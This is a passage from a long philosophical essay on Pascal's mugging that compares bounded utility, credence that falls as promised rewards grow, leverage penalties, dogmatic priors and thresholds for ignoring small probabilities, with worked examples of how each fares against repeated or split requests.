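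A harder case doesn't involve that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. God will expel her from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1 whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and still stays, and if she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway. The same is true of every piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

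If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues say she should ignore the argument for taking every piece. With finitely many options, at least one complete plan is best, and any best plan must include every piece that is better to take regardless of the rest. With infinitely many, no plan is best, because she can always improve a finite plan by adding one more piece. Rationality therefore doesn't require her to take every piece, and she can settle on some very large number.

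If Eve chooses one piece at a time, she can stay in the Garden by irrevocably committing to take the first million pieces and no more. Merely intending to stop isn't enough, because at piece 1,000,001 she will have the same reason to take it that she had for all the others. If she is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to a team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the rest do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. On this view, Eve's reasoning is sound, and she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself.

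The binding also has to be very strong. If Eve has even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, she is certain to slip infinitely often.

The same treatment applies to McGee's bets, where an agent that can bind itself picks a large number of bets and stops there. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather accept this than put a ceiling on utility, because some coherent preferences require unbounded utility. They imagine a Methuselah who would prefer any nonzero chance of extra life to a sure dollar, as long as the chance offered enough years, and they see nothing irrational in that preference.

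In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky likewise sees no reason why the right choice in the infinite case should be the limit of the right choices in the finite cases, since the value of taking all the bets isn't the limit of the values of taking the first ten, hundred or thousand. The commenter Neel Krishnaswami replied that this gives up too much, because the point of adding up expectations is that an agent can choose by expected value and end up with a good plan. Bounded utility guarantees this for McGee's bets.

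Satan's apple shows that McGee's argument does not prove that utility must be bounded. An agent can keep unbounded utility if it accepts that it will sometimes need to bind itself, or take a loss when it cannot. Neither McGee's Dutch book nor de Blanc's theorem directly describes the mugger's victim, who runs out of money after finitely many payments. Each of those payments has a well-defined expected gain by the victim's own estimates, so whether a ceiling on utility helps the victim has to be calculated separately.

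### What a ceiling does to a series of requests

The derivation in this part follows from the definitions and doesn't come from a published source. Let B be the distance between the agent's present utility and its ceiling. Suppose a single mugger either has the powers he claims and keeps all his promises, or lacks them and keeps none. Let p be the agent's credence that he has the powers.

1. If the mugger has his powers, everything he delivers over the whole series raises the agent's utility by at most B.
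2. If he doesn't, he delivers nothing. The expected gain from the whole series is therefore at most pB.
3. Each time the agent accepts a request, the price is less than the expected utility which that promise adds to the promises it already holds. These additions sum to at most pB, so the prices do too.

With p at one in a billion and B at 10 billion, the agent's total exposure to this mugger is 10 units, however many requests he makes. (The exact figure is a tiny fraction higher, because each payment moves the agent slightly further from its ceiling.)

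Suppose the mugger first promises enough to take the agent halfway to the ceiling. The promise is worth 5 units in expectation, so the agent accepts a price of 4. If he repeats the offer, it covers only half of the remaining distance and is worth 2.5, so the agent refuses to pay another 4. He can instead promise nearly all of the remaining distance, which is worth almost 5, and collect a second payment of 4. After that, he has almost no utility left to promise. Splitting the requests into penny payments doesn't raise his total above 10, as long as the agent's credence in the small promises is no higher than p.

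When an agent's credence falls as promises grow, a patient mugger might first keep a few small promises to build trust. If this raises the agent's credence in his later promises to 1 in 1,000, the cap rises to 10 million.

The third step also assumes that the agent considers the promises it already holds when it values a new one. An agent that valued each promise as if it were the first would pay 9 units for a promise to raise its utility to the ceiling, then pay 9 more for the same promise, and continue until it had nothing left.

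Even an agent that keeps proper accounts can lose a lot if many muggers approach it. In general, the cap on its total loss is qB, where q is the agent's credence that at least one of the promises comes true. For a single mugger, q is p. For unrelated muggers, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of delivering, q at first grows almost in proportion to their number. A hundred of them can take just under 10 units each and ruin an agent that started with 1,000 units, although the chance that any of them delivers is only 1 in 10 million. With a billion muggers, q is about 63 per cent and the cap is 6.3 billion units.

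How unrelated the muggers are depends on their stories. If a whole gang claims to come from the Seventh Dimension, and the agent gives a one-in-a-billion chance that such a place exists, the gang can take at most 10 units in total. If each mugger invents his own source of power, each adds the chance that his own story is true to q. A ceiling therefore limits how much the agent can lose to any one story, but muggers with different stories can together take everything it owns.

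### Where the ceiling should sit

An agent with a utility ceiling B refuses to pay a price c for any promise it believes with probability p if B is below c/p. Bostrom's Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, so he would keep his wallet if his ceiling were below 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 340 billion lifetimes of eighty years. If Pascal cares only about his own life, he could set his ceiling at a billion times the value of a long and happy life and still keep the wallet.

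He has much less room to set a low ceiling if he cares about other people. Suppose he thinks a trillion people may live after him and wants his utility to reflect each of their lives in full. He then needs a ceiling of about 29 quadrillion happy days, which is high enough for the mugger to talk him out of his wallet. If he lowers the ceiling enough to keep his wallet, he has to count some of those lives for less.

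Branwen argues that it is hard to choose the right ceiling, because muggers can exploit an agent whose ceiling is too high, while an agent whose ceiling is too low stops before its job is done. The ceiling could be based on the agent's capacity for pleasure and its lifespan, but an engineer might later upgrade the agent to feel three times as much pleasure or to live longer. An artificial Gandhi, built to reduce the suffering of all mankind, has a task that grows with the population.

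The upgrade also suggests a new offer, in which the mugger promises to raise the ceiling itself. This works only if the agent confuses its capacity for pleasure with its utility function. An agent judges a promise by the utility function it has when it chooses, and that function assigns no more than B even to a future in which the agent has a much higher ceiling. The agent might even pay to avoid the change, since its future self would be easier to mug.

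A very high ceiling gives little protection. In Kosonen's story, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. Over 20 million offers, the chance of even one head is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts, and Kosonen notes that Pascal would do so even with bounded utility, as long as his upper limit is very high and his lower limit very low.

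Satan then finds that he has misread his manual. The chance of heads is only one in Graham's number, which is far larger than a googolplex, so he raises the prize to a million times Graham's number of planets. A Pascal whose ceiling equalled the value of a hundred googolplex planets might have taken the first version of the deal, but he would refuse this one, because raising the prize stops working once its value reaches his ceiling.

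The economist Robert Aumann argued that utility has a ceiling. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument, if utility is unbounded, then for any chance above zero there is some prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing would leave them much worse off. But at low enough odds, most people would refuse the trade whatever the prize. The paper notes that a person could also refuse because a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better. That blocks Aumann's trade, but it makes any chance of such a life worth more than any finite good, so a mugger can still exploit the person by selling them that chance.

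### Life near the ceiling

Branwen's other objection is that an immortal agent limited to 20 billion units of pleasure would reach that limit after about a million years. Every action would then be equally worthless to it, so it would stop moving and starve.

This happens only if the agent can reach the limit. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes* gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 − e^(−fun). Its utility never reaches 1, so it always prefers more fun to less and never has a reason to stop moving. If it starved, it would also lose any future pleasure that its utility function still counts.

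The agent does become very cautious. At 20 units of fun, it is only about two parts in a billion below its ceiling, so it would refuse any amount of extra fun that came with a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of losing everything. This is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Yudkowsky objects in the comments on his post that a bounded agent will at some point prefer a 50 per cent chance of a decillion units of fun (10^33) to a 49.99 per cent chance of 3^^^3 units, which seems to him "simply stupid". A defender has to answer that beyond some point the extra fun really does matter that little, which is easier to believe of one person's pleasures than of other people's lives.

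Yudkowsky also argues that a ceiling doesn't remove the problems with infinite series. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed that of $1. He offers it 50 cents today, then a swap for 75 cents tomorrow, then for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. Each swap is an improvement, but an agent that always accepts never gets any money. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example for AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment. Under one utility function, the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step, so it has no best policy. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to the total. An agent that discounts later rewards escapes Yudkowsky's swaps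 for the same reason, since it would eventually lose more by waiting another day than it could gain from the few cents left.

This weakens McGee's case, since a ceiling prevents his Dutch book but not every ruinous infinite series. It doesn't affect the pB cap, which holds for any number of requests.

### Doubt about the ceiling

People can't inspect their own utility functions. Another commenter on *Trust in Bayes* asks whether someone who isn't certain that their utility is bounded should act as if it were unbounded, since much more would then be at stake. Suppose an agent gives 99 per cent credence to a utility function with a ceiling and 1 per cent to one without, and chooses by the weighted average. That average has no ceiling, so the mugger can still succeed. The promise must be worth about a hundred times as much as one that would persuade an agent sure its utility is unbounded, but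 it is no harder to make. Beckstead and Thomas reach the same result for doubts about which theory of value is correct.

To take a weighted average, though, the agent has to put both functions on a common scale, and expected utility theory doesn't supply one. Each function describes how the agent would rank gambles under one hypothesis about its values, and multiplying either by a positive number leaves those rankings unchanged. The agent could decide that the function it finally acts on must have a ceiling, however it handles its doubts. This keeps it safe, but the ceiling is then a policy the agent adopts, and we can no longer claim that it was part of the agent's preferences all along.

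### Choices that are worse for the people they affect

Kosonen raises a moral objection. Many people think the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it, so saving 1,000 lives is 1,000 times as good as saving one. She shows that an agent that combines this additive view with a bounded decision theory will sometimes choose prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

Carlsmith's example of 1,000 drowning people illustrates the problem simply, though it isn't Kosonen's proof. Suppose the rescuer values one rescue at 1 unit and has a ceiling of 90. The 1 per cent chance of saving everyone is then worth at most 0.9, so the rescuer saves one person at random instead, which gives each of the 1,000 a lower chance of surviving. With a higher ceiling, the same problem arises for larger numbers of people.

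An agent that cares only about itself doesn't face this objection, since it gives no weight to anyone else's prospects. An agent that cares about others can drop the additive view and say that extra lives add less value when there are already many. It then has to accept that the value of saving a stranger depends on how many other people are alive or safe, perhaps in places it knows nothing about. It can instead deny that an option must be better overall whenever it gives everyone better prospects. Both replies are hard to accept, and for an altruist this is probably the most serious drawback of a ceiling.

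### Ranking infinite expectations instead

Ord (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* that philosophers have adopted bounded utility too quickly. They do it to avoid infinite expected values, but a ceiling also changes how an agent ranks finite options, as the drowning case shows. He proposes to keep utility unbounded and use a richer set of numbers.

Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which add many different infinite numbers to the ordinary ones. He writes ω for the infinite number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … then equals ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, whereas in ordinary mathematics both are simply infinite. A St Petersburg ticket also has infinite value, but a 50% chance of a ticket is worth half as much, so an agent can distinguish the two.

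One drawback of Ord's method is that the value of the St Petersburg game depends on the order in which one adds up its possible prizes. For a sum such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running total swings ever more widely in both directions, even the sign of the answer depends on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the hyperreals. De Blanc's agent could face such sums if its utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor. Ord's method also values the St Petersburg ticket more highly than any prize it can pay, so an agent could trade a guaranteed infinite good for a ticket and be certain to regret it.

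None of this stops the mugger, because his promises and their expected values are all finite. Ord acknowledges that his theory remains fanatical, meaning that any ordinary chance of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, beats every finite outcome. He suspects that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that an agent may sometimes choose an option that isn't the best. In the mugging, paying would then be the better choice, but the agent would still be free to refuse.

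## Letting credence fall as the promise grows

An agent with unbounded utility can still refuse the mugger if its credence falls fast enough as the promised reward rises. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal reasons this way about promises of livres, and gives in only after agreeing to a single credence for every promise.

### Naming the odds first

In *Counting on numbers* (2009), the philosopher Peter Baumann compares this mistake to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. The game is the same if the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1, because that is true whenever m is greater than n. Pascal goes first when he names his odds, and the mugger only has to name a larger number of happy days.

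Baumann advises Pascal to give larger promises less credence, and notes that the mugger never objects when Pascal reasons this way about livres.

In *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong user replies that magic is different from money. A man may have 100 livres but not 20,000, whereas if he has the magic to produce one happy day, he may be able to produce a quadrillion just as easily. Pascal's credence should then depend on how likely the mugger is to have magic, regardless of how many days he promises.

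Baumann's view that credence should fall towards zero as the promise grows faces a serious difficulty. Let q be Pascal's credence that the mugger can and will deliver any finite amount he promises. Pascal's credence in each particular promise can't be lower than q, so if q is above zero, the expected reward grows without limit as the promise grows. His credence can keep falling towards zero only if q is exactly zero, which means he must be certain that nobody with unlimited power is making him an honest offer.

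Branwen argues that there can't be a minimum credence for every promise, because there are infinitely many possible promises and the credences would add up to infinity. This would rule out such a minimum if the credences were in rival outcomes, only one of which could happen. But Pascal's credence in a promise of 1,000 days is his credence that the mugger would deliver 1,000 days if he promised them. Credences of this kind don't have to add up to 1, just as a friend can be 90 per cent reliable about every errand he might promise to run.

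Branwen also imagines the mugger as an arbitrary computer program. The fraction of such programs that would pay out as promised is then like the fraction of programs that ever halt, which no program can compute. He concludes that the agent can't state its credence before it hears the offer. But hearing the offer doesn't help, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will pay out a particular sum. He also draws a more modest and sounder conclusion, that every agent's prior will be wrong somewhere, so it is worth asking which errors do the least damage.

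### Few people can affect very many

The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for credence to fall that doesn't depend on how the mugger gets his powers. According to Branwen, Hanson suggested that a random person's claims about what he can do correlate only weakly with whether huge numbers of people actually get hurt.

Suppose a world contains a million people, and one of them can decide what happens to all the others. Someone who knows only that they live in this world has a one-in-a-million chance of being that person. In a world of 3^^^^3 people, the chance is 1 in 3^^^^3. The prior probability that one particular person can save R others therefore carries a penalty factor of about 1/R. Multiplying this factor by R lives gives an expected reward of about one life, however many lives the mugger mentions.

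Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and makes it more precise. He counts someone as solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes runs through at most ten people's decisions. He also assumes that at most ten decisions of similar importance can settle any one person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people.

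Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal alone, so a penalty based on the number of people affected wouldn't apply to the offer. But Yudkowsky notes that the argument also works for nodes in a causal network. If Pascal's life lasts for quadrillions of days, very few of those days can be the one on which he earns all the rest.

Branwen objects that the penalty makes people too pessimistic about ordinary large-scale problems. Global warming, for example, may affect billions or trillions of future people. If the chance of affecting X people is 1/X, we should start by assuming that humanity's chance of doing anything about it is one in billions or trillions.

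Yudkowsky answers that evidence can easily overcome a starting credence that small. He supposes that reachable galaxies could one day support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that about 100 billion humans have lived so far. The prior chance of being among the few on whom that future depends is then roughly 1 in 10^68. This is about the chance of correctly guessing 226 coin flips in a row, and anyone who watches 226 flips comes to believe in a sequence that was just as improbable beforehand. He reckons that looking around an ordinary room gives enough evidence that one is an early human, as long as simulations and hallucinations of such rooms are not too common.

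Branwen's other objection is harder to answer. If the universe contains infinitely many people, every one of them could be in a position to affect X others, so such positions would no longer be rare. Yudkowsky replies only that infinity may be at fault if the problems don't arise without it.

### Evidence that can't get through

The leverage penalty causes a different problem when the stakes are much larger than 10^80. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and his victim gives the claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky to prove his powers. The victim still refuses, because overcoming this prior would take roughly a googol bits of evidence, more than any human brain can receive. Even the chance that all the victim's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is greater than one in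 a googolplex.

A few days later, a colleague shows the victim some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, all of whom our actions today would affect. Under the penalty, the victim therefore has to reject the equations, despite the evidence for them, because of what they would allow someone to do.

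Yudkowsky later saw that the victim could behave more sensibly than this. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3^^^3 lives, and the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The victim's credence rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3. That is still negligible, but multiplied by 3^^^3 lives it gives an expected reward of a billion lives, so the victim pays. The mugger can't charge more by promising more lives, because the price he can charge now depends on the strength of his evidence.

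The victim is also still practically certain that the mugger is lying, which Yudkowsky finds suspicious. Suppose, for example, the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth, a particular long shot will win tomorrow's horse race. The victim pays five dollars because of the mugger's story but gives no weight to his tip, even though the sky is still open overhead.

Someone who gives a claim a prior of 1 in 10^100, and then sees evidence for it at ten billion to one, should suspect that they misjudged the evidence or the prior rather than settle on 1 in 10^90. Yudkowsky says that in this position he would abandon the tiny prior and listen to the mugger.

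The laws of probability make this hard to combine with a tiny prior. Suppose the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing the sky open, and expects to give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest if it does. The victim's credence today must then be at least one in a quadrillion, which is enough for Branwen's mugger. Yudkowsky has his own mugger argue this way, and he concedes that his reply is incoherent. He defends it by saying that people have limited computing power and can't foresee everything their beliefs imply, but that defense is weak once somebody has pointed out the implication.

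### Penalties and infinite sums

Yudkowsky also wanted the penalty to give the agent's options finite expected utilities, which de Blanc's theorem rules out for many priors. A leverage penalty alone can't do this. If the credence in saving R lives is 1/R, the credence in saving R + 1 lives is 1/(R + 1), and so on, each of the infinitely many possibilities adds one life to the expected total. He therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty and expected the sum to converge.

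Alex Mennen, in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, doubts that the leverage argument can secure this for an agent that values every life equally. He asks what policy such an agent should choose if it has many copies. Suppose one of 3^^^3 copies meets a being who really does control the simulation they live in and will kill the others unless that copy pays five dollars. The copies all reason alike, so a policy of paying saves them whichever copy the being approaches, and no particular copy has to be lucky enough to have the leverage.

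A defender can reply that a world with 3^^^3 copies and only ordinary liars is far more likely. In that world, the policy of paying costs an enormous number of copies five dollars each, which is enough to make paying a mistake. But there could also be (3^^^3)^2 copies, of which 3^^^3 meet genuine controllers, each holding the lives of 3^^^3 others. That makes paying worthwhile again, but the defender can then imagine a world of the same size with only liars, which reverses the conclusion. Mennen compares the argument to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge.

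Mennen earlier tried to get an answer by considering only a few outcomes, and some readers concluded that people whose utility grows in proportion to the number of lives should pay. He now calls that approach a mistake, because the answer depends on which outcomes one leaves out. He concludes that utility shouldn't grow in proportion to the number of lives.

Someone could avoid the regress by considering only their own payment and treating themselves as a random draw from everyone who exists. Mennen thinks this gives the wrong odds for an agent that counts every life equally. Suppose a world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it bets on the number. A correct bet on two people pays off twice, once for each person, so the agent should accept odds of up to 2 to 1 on the two-person world. If the agent gives larger worlds extra weight for this reason, and the expected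 population is infinite, the probabilities it needs are undefined.

### A prior chosen for its consequences

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who has learned Baumann's lesson. He refuses to name one credence and gives the mugger a formula instead. His credence that he will receive x days of bliss, if the mugger promises them, is

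1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

He gives about a one-in-a-billion chance of receiving a single promised day. For large promises, his credence falls almost in proportion to the number of days promised. The expected reward is always less than a millionth of a day, so he thinks his wallet is safe.

The mugger then introduces his Boss. For any promise of x days, she says, another 2^x people from the Seventh Dimension are silently promising Pascal the same thing. Hiller and Hasan add up the expected rewards over all the promises the mugger might make and find that the total has no limit. For example, if each person promises 40 days, there are about a trillion promisers, and Pascal's formula gives him an expected reward of about 42,000 days. If he gives the Boss's story only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, promises of 84 days each bring the expected reward back up to a day and a half.

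Pascal replaces x in his formula with 2^x, so that his credence falls exponentially, and again the offer isn't worth taking. The mugger complains that this is ad hoc. Pascal was content with the first formula until he heard about the Boss, and he admits his only reason for the new one is that it lets him keep his wallet.

The complaint applies to any prior that an agent adopts to avoid paying muggers. Critics call such an agent dogmatic because its only reason for being extremely confident that certain claims are false is that it dislikes what would follow from them. People are supposed to form beliefs first and then use them to make decisions.

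A defender can answer that everyone starts with assumptions of this kind. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 flips as equally likely must still give heads a 50 per cent chance on the last flip. To learn anything from the first 99, they have to start by assuming that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Experience can't justify this assumption, because learning from experience already relies on it. People make it because they couldn't get by without it, and the dogmatist says the same about distrusting enormous promises.

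The comparison helps the dogmatist less than it seems to, because many other assumptions would also make learning possible, such as favouring simple hypotheses in every case but one. Usefulness alone is therefore not a reason to choose one of these assumptions over the others. Hanson's argument is a better defence because its reason for lowering credence in proportion to the promised payoff doesn't depend on protecting the agent's money.

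With a dogmatic prior, an agent can still take sensible long shots. A voter in a close election may have about a 1 in N chance of changing a result that affects N people, and a penalty of this size doesn't make the vote worthless. But the prior doesn't help an agent that already knows the odds, like the dying woman with the devil's tickets.

Hiller and Hasan prefer a different solution. They argue that for every far-fetched reward for paying, there is an equally likely one for refusing, so the two sets cancel. In their example, a stranger in the alley asks the mugger how likely it is that one of his friends will reward Pascal for refusing. Pascal finds no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his word.

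They also argue that the request for money is evidence against the mugger's claim, since a being with such powers would be unlikely to need it. This lowers Pascal's credence in the powers but doesn't make the rewards for paying and refusing exactly equal. Yudkowsky argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that even if they were equal at first, hearing the mugger promise to save people would tip the balance slightly toward paying, which is enough to decide the choice at such stakes.

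### Branwen's case for proportional decay

Branwen compares slow, proportional and fast decay in credence by asking how a mugger would attack each. If credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, a patient mugger can keep raising the promise until the agent accepts.

Proportional and fast decay both stop this, because an agent that has refused a promise at a given price will also refuse a larger promise at that price. Branwen rejects fast decay because a mugger can exploit it by splitting a large request into many small ones. Suppose an agent treats dollars as utility and gives a promise of R dollars a credence of 1/R². It refuses to pay $20 for a promised $100,000, since its expected reward is a thousandth of a cent. The mugger then asks for a penny 2,000 times and promises $50 each time. The agent's credence in a $50 promise is 1 in 2,500, so it expects 2 cents for each penny and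 accepts every request. In total, it pays the $20 it first refused to pay, for the same promised $100,000.

Making the agent more suspicious doesn't solve this. Branwen considers an agent that assigns a 2 per cent probability to a mugger's promise of a dollar for a penny. If its designer cuts that to just under 1 per cent, the agent refuses. The mugger can then make 100 billion smaller requests, each for a sliver of a penny in return for a reward small enough for the agent to find believable.

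According to Branwen, an agent with proportional decay has neither weakness. It gives the same answer to one big request as to a billion small ones, because the expected rewards add up to the same total however the mugger divides them. It therefore accepts both the penny request and the $20 request, or refuses both. He concludes that a prior should fall in simple proportion to the offer.

He also looks for a reason to adopt this prior other than its resistance to muggers. The number 3^^^^3 has a short description in our mathematical notation, but its description might be enormously long in other languages. He suggests that the description's length, averaged over all languages, would equal the size of the number.

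This wouldn't give him proportional decay even if it were true. Under a simplicity prior, a description n bits long gets a credence of about 1 in 2^n, which falls far faster than 1/n. The averaging is doubtful too. A program that translates one general-purpose programming language into another has a fixed length, so the shortest description of any number in the second language is longer than in the first by at most that length.

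### Splitting under proportional decay

Branwen himself finds it strange that, under proportional decay, an agent expects the same gain from a promise of any size. If it gives a promise of 10 quadrillion units a chance of 1 in a quadrillion, it gives a promise of 1,000 quadrillion a chance of 1 in 100 quadrillion, and expects 10 units from either. A mugger therefore can't get more by raising the promise, but can make many small promises and charge for each.

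The calculations below follow from the definitions and don't come from a published source. Suppose the agent judges each request separately and its credence in a promise of R dollars is 1/R^a, with dollars again standing in for utility. The mugger wants a total of $20 and promises a total of $1,000,000, either in one request or in 2,000 requests, each asking for a penny and promising $500.

| Decay | One request for $20 | Each of 2,000 requests for a penny | Total expected from the 2,000 |
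|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a = 1/2) | expects $1,000, accepts | expects $22.36, accepts | $44,721 |
| Proportional (a = 1) | expects $1, refuses | expects $1, accepts | $2,000 |
| Fast (a = 2) | expects $0.000001, refuses | expects $0.002, refuses | $4 |

The proportional agent refuses to pay $20 at once but then pays it in pennies. Branwen thought this agent would avoid that reversal.

The general rule takes two steps. A single promise of R has an expected reward of R × 1/R^a, or R^(1−a). If the mugger splits it into n equal parts, each part has an expected reward of (R/n)^(1−a), and n of them add up to

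n × (R/n)^(1−a) = n^a × R^(1−a).

Splitting therefore multiplies the total expected reward by n^a. (The formula holds as long as each part is at least a dollar, since the credence would otherwise exceed 1.) With proportional decay the factor is n, so splitting into 2,000 parts raises the expected reward from $1 to $2,000. Splitting changes nothing only if a is zero, but then credence doesn't fall at all and escalation works, so no value of a protects the agent from both tactics.

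Fast decay even does better than proportional decay in this example. The mugger needs only 21 requests of about 95 cents each against the proportional agent, but nearly 4,500 requests of less than half a cent each against the fast-decay agent. Both agents would fully believe a promise of $1, and the fast-decay agent is more suspicious of any larger promise. A different starting credence could reverse the order, so the example doesn't show that fast decay is always safer.

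The same effect appears in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*. A mugger offers to save 3^^^3 lives for $5, and his victim gives this a credence of exactly 1 in 3^^^3. The expected reward is one life, and the victim refuses because other charities do more good for the money. He then offers a penny for 3^^^3/500 lives. His credence in this smaller promise is 500 in 3^^^3, so the expected reward is still one life, and he pays.

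Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to add a complexity penalty, since 3^^^3/500 takes longer to describe than 3^^^3. But the mugger can keep the reward at 3^^^3 lives and ask for a penny, a promise no more complicated than the one the victim refused at $5. A complexity penalty lowers the expected reward of each request, and the mugger can lower his price to match.

Proportional decay limits how much an agent will pay for a single request, but not how many requests the agent will accept. The Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue never expects more than a millionth of a day of bliss from one promise, so he will never pay more than the equivalent of about 0.09 seconds of bliss for it. A mugger would need more than a million requests to take a whole day's worth from him, and answering them might burden Pascal more than the payments would.

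### Whether the price should affect credence

Branwen's conclusion holds if the agent's credence depends on the price as well as the reward. Suppose its credence in a promise is

s × c/R,

where c is the price, R is the promised reward and s is a constant. The expected reward is then s × c, so the agent accepts every request if s is above 1 and refuses every request if s is below 1. This fits Branwen's own description, in which an agent with a constant of 0.9 accepts no muggings and an agent with a constant of 1.1 accepts them all.

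With s at 0.9, the agent gives a promise of $1,000,000 for $20 a credence of 18 in a million. It gives a promise of $500 for a penny the same credence, because the ratio of price to reward hasn't changed. It expects $18 for its $20 and 0.9 cents for its penny, so it refuses both. Raising the promise doesn't help the mugger either, and neither does repeating it. (Splitting would also fail if the agent judged all the requests together.)

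It makes some sense to consider the price when judging a promise, because a bargain that is far too good for the buyer is evidence that the seller doesn't mean to deliver. A stranger who sells a gold watch for $5 is probably selling a fake, since someone with a real one would ask for more. A promise of a million dollars for $20 is suspicious for the same reason.

But this reasoning doesn't support the exact formula. If the mugger raises his price from $20 to $40 and promises the same reward, the formula doubles the agent's credence. An agent with a constant of 1.1 expects to profit by a tenth of whatever it pays, so it would do better to ask him to charge more. And if a friend promises to cook dinner and asks for nothing in return, the formula gives the dinner a probability of zero.

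The formula also makes credence depend on facts unrelated to the mugger, such as the wealth of the person he asks to pay. If the price is measured in utility, $5 is a higher price for a poor person than for a rich one. The formula then implies that if two people have the same evidence, use the same constant and would value the promised reward equally, the poorer one should have more trust that he will keep his word. In a lottery with numbered balls, by contrast, the ticket price has no effect on which ball is drawn.

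With s at 0.9, the agent can't make ordinary bargains either. Suppose a friend who has always repaid his debts asks for $20 today and promises $25 tomorrow. The agent gives him a 72 per cent chance of paying, so it expects $18 and refuses. Branwen would let s rise as people prove reliable. But if s rises to 1.2 for this friend, the agent will also accept his promise of a million dollars for $20, or of a quadrillion for everything it owns.

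A constant below 1 protects the agent because it keeps the expected reward below the price. The agent can choose such a constant without learning anything about the mugger. In effect, it has decided to refuse him and then chosen a credence that makes refusing look better.

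## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

An agent can also keep its credence unchanged but ignore very small probabilities when it makes choices. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of Daniel, proposed this in 1714 to put a sensible price on the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. In the translation Kosonen quotes, Nicolaus writes that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation.

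In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that agents that maximise expected utility in the St Petersburg game and in Pascal's mugging will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. He concludes that an agent should set very small probabilities to zero before it calculates, whatever the stakes. The mugger's promise is then worth nothing, so an agent that paid him would only lose the payment.

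Kosonen collects several proposed thresholds. The last column of the table below shows roughly what the St Petersburg game is worth to an agent that ignores every prize less likely than the threshold. Each prize it keeps adds one unit to that value.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | 13 units |
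| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between the daily death risks of men aged 47 and 37 | 17 units |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal, within reason | 50 units |

Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, so under that threshold he would keep his wallet. Branwen's agent gives its mugger a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance, which is above the threshold, so it still pays until it is broke. Kosonen, crediting Beckstead and Thomas, makes the general point that no threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles without also ruling out acceptable ones. With unbounded utility, an agent will give up any certain good for a large enough prize at odds just above its threshold, even though those odds are hardly better than odds just below it. Making the threshold vague reduces this problem a little.

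Nicholas J. J. Smith calls such chances rationally negligible probabilities and makes a weaker claim than Monton. According to Kosonen, he holds that an agent may ignore them but doesn't have to. His main concern is a relative of the St Petersburg game with infinitely many outcomes. When there are finitely many outcomes, his view lets the agent set its threshold below every relevant probability, in which case it would not ignore any of the mugger's claims.

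### Sotala's lifetime of deals

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala looks for a threshold that isn't arbitrary. The usual reason for multiplying payoffs by probabilities is that winnings average out over many deals, as with Branwen's coin flips. Sotala argues that this reason doesn't apply if nobody could ever take enough deals for their winnings to average out.

In his example, a stranger offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and the agent thinks there is a 10^-21 chance that the stranger will deliver. An agent that accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals. It should expect the chance that even one of them will succeed to be about two in a trillion.

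Sotala therefore proposes that an agent ignore a probability if

(number of such deals it can make in its life) × (probability) < 1.

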